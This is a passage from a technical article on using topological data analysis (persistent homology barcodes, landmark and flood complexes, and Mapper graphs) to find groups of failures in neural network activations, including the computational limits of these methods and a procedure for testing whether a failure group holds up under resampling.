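|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.15 | 86% | Almost 0% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 4,096 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Less than 0.01% |
| 22,000 | 22 | Almost 0% | 95% |

A sample of 22,000 would be large enough, but it has 1.8 trillion possible triangles.

Drawing many small samples and averaging their barcodes doesn't solve this. A sample of 150 contains two or more inputs from the group only 1% of the time, so the group can rarely form its own cluster, and the average mostly reflects samples without it. The average also depends on sample size, because larger samples from the same source have shorter gaps between neighbours. An operator therefore can't apply an alarm threshold set on batches of 150 to batches of 500.

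An analyst who already has the labels can oversample the errors. This makes the group visible, but the barcode then describes a mix of inputs the model never receives in use, and the analyst can't compare it with barcodes of ordinary batches.

### Landmarks and complexes for millions of points

Landmark methods usually start with a random point and then repeatedly add the point farthest from all those chosen so far, as *Data-driven macroscopic dynamics of complex networks using Topological Data Analysis* (2026) describes. If the data are the six points on a line plus an odd input at 20, and the first landmark is 1, the second is 20. A random choice of two points would include the odd input only 29% of the time.

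Choosing landmarks this way favours isolated inputs, which helps if the failures are isolated but not if they are inside a dense cluster. It also ignores how many inputs a region contains, so a landmark may represent two inputs or 2,000.

A witness complex connects landmarks when other data points lie suitably close to them, so the remaining points still have some influence. But it can be slow to build. In *The Flood Complex*, Graf, Pellizzoni and colleagues (2025) needed more than 20 minutes to build one common version with 100 landmarks and a million other points.

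The paper's own method divides the space between the landmarks into triangles and tetrahedra. It then grows a ball around every data point and adds each triangle or tetrahedron once the balls cover it completely. The resulting complex is small because it uses only landmarks as corners, but the radius at which each part is added depends on all the data.

In one experiment, a million points were scattered in a cube, leaving either 10 or 20 ball-shaped holes, and a classifier was trained to tell which from the barcodes.

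| Method | Accuracy | Time per point set |
|---|---|---|
| Flood complex, 2,000 landmarks | 98% | 1.1 s |
| Standard complex on a sample of 20,000 points | 85% | 1.8 s |
| Standard complex on all points | 94% | 134 s |

The smallest holes had a radius of 0.1 in a cube with sides of 5. A filled region of that size would contain about 34 of the million points but, on average, less than one of the 20,000 in the sample, so the hole looks like an ordinary gap there. Sampling hides small failure regions in the same way.

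The flood complex doesn't solve the problem for activation space, though. Graf and colleagues measured its speed in only two to five dimensions, and the number of blocks grows quickly with the dimension. In a 512-dimensional layer, 150 landmarks in general position form a single block that contains all the others, so the method would start with the same 10⁴⁵ blocks as before. To use it, an analyst would first have to compress the activations to a few coordinates, which could remove the differences between activations for right and wrong answers.

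*Persistence Meets Resistance* (Kolbe and Mayr, 2026) shows how to approximate a barcode in time proportional to the number of points, provided that the data have limited diameter and doubling dimension. The doubling dimension is the smallest δ such that any ball can be covered by 2^δ balls of half its radius. Covering a dataset with balls a sixteenth of its radius means halving the radius four times, which can take up to 2^(4δ) balls. That is up to 4,096 balls for δ = 3, but about a trillion for δ = 10, far more than there are data points.

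Without such limits, computing a sufficiently accurate approximation is provably at least as hard as computing the rank of a matrix. McCabe (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Approximating the Vietoris-Rips Filtration*, constructs datasets for which the number of blocks needed grows faster than linearly with the number of points, even for approximations with a fixed relative error. These are worst cases, and activations may be much easier to approximate if they vary in only a few directions. An analyst should therefore estimate the dimension of the activations before relying on an approximation.

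### What the stability theorem guarantees

Papers often justify using barcodes with the stability theorem, which limits how much a barcode can change when the points change. Suppose every point in one set lies within ε of some point in another, and vice versa. If r is the distance between points, the ends of matched bars differ by at most 2ε, and any unmatched bar is at most 4ε long.

For example, the points 1 and 11 can represent the six points on a line. Every point is within 1 of its representative, so ε = 1. The long bar grows from 8 to 10, which is the largest change the theorem allows, and the four bars of length 1 disappear.

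If the full data also contain an unusual input at 20 that the sample misses, ε rises to 9, the distance from that input to the nearest sampled point. The ends of the bars could then move by up to 18, almost the width of the whole dataset. The guarantee depends on the input farthest from any sampled point, so it is weakest when the sample misses a rare and unusual input.

The theorem also concerns only the positions of the activations, not whether the model's answers are correct. A wrong answer affects the barcode in the same way as a right answer at the same position. Correcting half the labels in a test set, for example, would change the model's recorded failures but leave the activations and the barcode unchanged.

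The theorem also does not guarantee that a large change in the points will show up in the barcode. If every activation in a batch shifted by the same amount in the same direction, the distances within the batch would stay the same, and so would its barcode. A kNN detector could flag the shift because it compares the batch with the training data.

Researchers can estimate how much sampling affects a barcode. Datta and colleagues cite results showing that bootstrap estimates, which resample the data with replacement, converge under certain conditions. However, according to *Topological Periodicity Test (TopPT) via Confidence Bound of Time-Delay Embeddings* (2025), the standard bootstrap has no theoretical guarantee for Vietoris–Rips barcodes. The paper's method instead draws smaller subsamples and measures how far the full sample extends beyond them. The result can indicate whether a loop is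 likely to be real, but not whether the model fails on the inputs that form it.

### How noise hides a loop

Small errors in many coordinates can together move a point a long way. Damrich and colleagues placed 1,000 points on a circle of radius 1, embedded the circle in spaces of up to 50 dimensions and added independent noise to every coordinate. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, ordinary persistent homology stopped detecting the circle at about 30 dimensions.

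The reason is that noise with standard deviation σ adds an average of 2σ²d to the squared distance between two points in d dimensions. The table applies this formula to two points at the same place on the circle and two on opposite sides.

| Dimensions | Typical distance, same place | Typical distance, opposite sides | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.06 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 1.94 | 2.78 | 1.4 |
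| 50 | 2.50 | 3.20 | 1.3 |
| 512 | 8.00 | 8.25 | 1.03 |

In 512 dimensions, all the points are almost equally far apart. Edges across the circle appear soon after edges along it, so the loop fills in almost as soon as it forms. This is consistent with the stability theorem, because noise at this level moves each point by about 5.7, far more than the circle's radius.

Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams*, prove a general version for a fixed number of points. As the dimension d grows, the H0 bars lengthen in proportion to √d, and the H1 barcode doesn't converge to that of the original data. The H0 result suggests another explanation for long bars in unfamiliar batches. Noisier activations would raise the mean lifetime even if the clusters were otherwise the same.

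Activations don't follow this model exactly, because their variation isn't independent from neuron to neuron and training may suppress much of it. The results mean that the absence of a long H1 bar is weak evidence that no loop exists, though they don't show that every loop in activation space is an accident.

Hiraoka and colleagues reduce the problem with a form of principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most. Damrich and colleagues object that this requires knowing the true number of dimensions. Their own method, which did better in their tests, links each point to its nearest neighbours and measures distances by random walks on the resulting graph. Two points are close if many short routes connect them, so a single misleading edge has little effect.

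These distances reliably recovered the circle in 50 dimensions and did best on average across six sets of gene-activity data with known cycles. Computing them takes little time compared with computing the barcode. But they didn't help on every shape, and they sometimes required dense sampling, which makes the barcode take longer to compute. Damrich and colleagues suggest trying them on neural network activations. For failure prediction, an analyst would have to check that the random walks don't smooth away small groups of errors.

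### Mapper on 300,000 activations

Mapper avoids most of this computation because it clusters only the points within each bin and never builds triangles. In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) applied Mapper to 300,000 images, 300 from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each image, they took the activations at one random position in a layer of an image classifier. They used the length of the activation vector as the lens and divided its range into 70 bins.

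Dividing the images evenly among bins that don't overlap would reduce the number of pairs involved in clustering from 45 billion to about 640 million. But bins of equal width rarely fill evenly, and if half the images fell into one bin, that bin alone would have 11 billion pairs. GTDA avoids such oversized bins, but it took 7.24 hours to run on 1.3 million ImageNet images, which is acceptable for an occasional audit but not for every new input.

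Choosing the settings is the harder problem. Rathore and colleagues published graphs with overlaps of 20%, 30% and 50%. They set the largest distance at which the clustering algorithm treats points as neighbours either to 1,000 for all layers or to a value adapted to each layer, which ranged from 260 to 1,750. In the last layer, the fixed value was almost four times the adapted one, so it could merge clusters that the adapted value might keep apart.

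The number of bins can also determine whether a failure group appears. Suppose 60 failures lie apart from all other inputs, and their lens values are spread evenly over 10 of 70 bins. Each bin then contains at least six failures, so the clustering algorithm can form a node, because it requires five points in a neighbourhood. With 140 bins, each bin contains three failures, or 4.5 on average with a 50% overlap, and the algorithm would discard most or all of the group as noise.

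Rathore and colleagues found several branches that make sense to a person, including one where images of animal legs separate from images of faces. In a second classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, they show one node that splits into horses and deer and another that splits into frogs and cats. Both splits come from the same layer, but the graph with the horse and deer split has 40 bins with a 20% overlap, while the graph with the frog and cat split has 100 bins with a 40% overlap. The paper doesn't say whether either split also appears with the other's settings. It warns that users may adjust the settings until they see what they want.

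The leg–face branch still stood out when principal component analysis was applied to its points and about 86,000 neighbouring ones. This is good evidence that the structure isn't purely a product of Mapper. The paper doesn't report whether the classifier makes more mistakes on any branch. It suggests that engineers could use a split between two commonly confused classes to decide where to add training data, but doesn't test this.

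Theory is only of limited help in choosing Mapper's settings. Carrière, Michel and Oudot (2018) derived a way to choose them, but it requires a large enough sample from a well-behaved distribution, with no populated region that is too sparse. Rathore and colleagues couldn't verify that their activations met this requirement, even with 300,000 of them, and a rare failure group makes it harder to meet. Brown and colleagues (2020) showed that, under certain assumptions, two Mapper graphs are close if their points come from the same distribution. Rathore and colleagues think the gap between such results and practice is still large.

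### Repeating the graph

An analyst can test directly whether a failure group depends on the settings or on a few particular inputs.

1. Set aside part of the labelled data. Choose the lens and a range of reasonable settings before looking at any graph, for example three numbers of bins, three overlaps and two clustering distances.
2. For each of the 18 combinations, draw 20 random subsets containing 80% of the remaining inputs and build a graph from each. Draw them without replacement, because duplicate inputs could make a sparse region look dense.
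3. For each failure group in the original graph, find the most similar group in every new graph. One measure of similarity is the number of inputs the two groups share, divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. Count only inputs that were in the subset.
4. Record how often the similarity exceeds a threshold chosen in advance, such as 0.5.
5. Measure the error rate of the groups that keep reappearing on the data set aside in step 1.

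If the original group has 40 inputs in the subset, its best match has 50, and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. The minimum group size should shrink with the subset. A group of 15 will have about 12 members in an 80% subset, so a fixed minimum of 15 would exclude it even if it were perfectly stable.

The procedure requires 360 graphs. If each took as long as GTDA's ImageNet run, one machine would need about 109 days, so for large datasets an analyst would have to run the graphs in parallel or test fewer combinations. Even a group that appears in every graph still needs the final error check, because a dense cluster of correctly classified images can be just as stable as a cluster of failures.
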